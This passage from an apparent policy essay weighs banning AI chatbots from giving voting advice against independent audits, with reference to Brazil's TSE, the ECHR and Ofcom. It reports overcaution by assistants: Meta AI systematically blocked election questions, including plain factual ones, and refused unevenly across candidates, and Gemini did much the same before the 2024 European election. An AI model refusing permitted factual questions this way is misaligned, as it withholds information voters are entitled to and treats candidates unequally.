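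Equal treatment is a stronger argument for a ban in principle. An assistant that recommends nobody cannot overlook the CDA or direct Tisza's supporters to other parties. But a ban treats candidates equally only if the assistant refuses as reliably for each of them, and Meta AI did not. A regulator enforcing a ban must therefore count refusals for each candidate, which takes about as much testing as counting recommendations.

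Erikson argues that the ban ignores how assistants can help people who find existing tools difficult. She notes that an assistant can start from whatever a person already knows. The German test of Gemini supports her argument, since people with little interest in politics gained the most.

Two experiments at Tilburg University, with 144 and 159 participants, compared ordinary voting advice applications with versions that had a built-in chatbot. The chatbot versions led to greater political knowledge and a better user experience. However, these chatbots only explained the applications' statements, while a fixed method still matched users to parties. The experiments are therefore good evidence for letting chatbots explain politics, but they provide very little evidence on whether chatbots should choose a party for the user. A narrower ban could forbid chatbots from choosing a party while still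 allowing them to explain politics.

Refusals can also keep plain facts from voters. In March, Meta AI was the only assistant in ITS Rio's test that did not rank candidates, because it systematically blocked questions about the election. This complied fully with the ban, but a voter who only wanted a list of the candidates would not have got one. Gemini had blocked election questions in much the same way before the 2024 European election.

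The TSE partly addresses this problem with ChatVote, its own AI assistant. ChatVote tells voters where to vote, how to justify an absence and when the deadlines are, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026). European electoral authorities could offer a similar assistant without any new powers over OpenAI. But ChatVote helps only with procedure, so someone who wants to compare two candidates' health policies still has to ask elsewhere.

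Restricting chatbot voting advice also raises the issue of freedom of expression. It is debatable whether a language model's output counts as OpenAI's speech, but the voter's claim is simpler because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to receive information. A government that restricts this right must show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society.

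A European ban would have some chance of surviving a court challenge. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UK's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight, partly because campaigners could still use other media. A government defending a chatbot ban could likewise argue that voters can still use StemWijzer, read newspapers and talk to other people. But the UK ban covered paid messages broadcast to people who had not asked for them. A ban on answering voters' own questions would be harder to justify, especially if a milder measure would improve the answers.

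### Audits, and who would run them

As a milder measure, Erikson proposes that companies write internal policies on elections and voting advice, and that independent auditors check the policies, the safeguards and the quality of the advice. Auditors would publish their findings, newspapers would report them, and companies would improve their products to keep their users and avoid stricter laws. She expects companies to respond to audits faster than governments can regulate.

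The AP's two studies were much like small audits, and press coverage of them brought little visible response from the companies, which is a reason not to rely on publicity. An audit would be more useful if an authority could order the company to fix the problems the auditor found. Someone would also have to set a pass mark, or each company could choose a test that it was sure to pass.

Erikson's ideal overseer is a politically independent agency for digital communications, but she admits that countries such as Canada have no suitable one. In the UK, Ofcom has the technical staff and the power to demand information, but no mandate over voting advice. The Electoral Commission knows elections and the parties, but would have to build technical expertise. Either would need a new law to make OpenAI hand over its records.

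As a stopgap, she suggests that governments or the companies fund universities and civil society groups and give them access to data. The agreement between ITS Rio and the Brazilian prosecutors is close to this, since the institute tests and the prosecutors approach the companies, but the institute lacks inside information. It had to use free accounts and a dozen questions, whereas the figures showing Meta AI's unequal refusals came from Meta under a court order. The judges in that case called for effective auditing of platforms' algorithms.

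Her third option is for companies to hire their own auditors, as the Digital Services Act already requires of the largest services. This would be the quickest to set up and need the least public money, but an auditor who depends on OpenAI to renew the contract has a reason to be lenient. An authority could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

Whoever runs the audits would have to repeat them often, because an audit of Meta AI from March 2026 would have been badly outdated by May.
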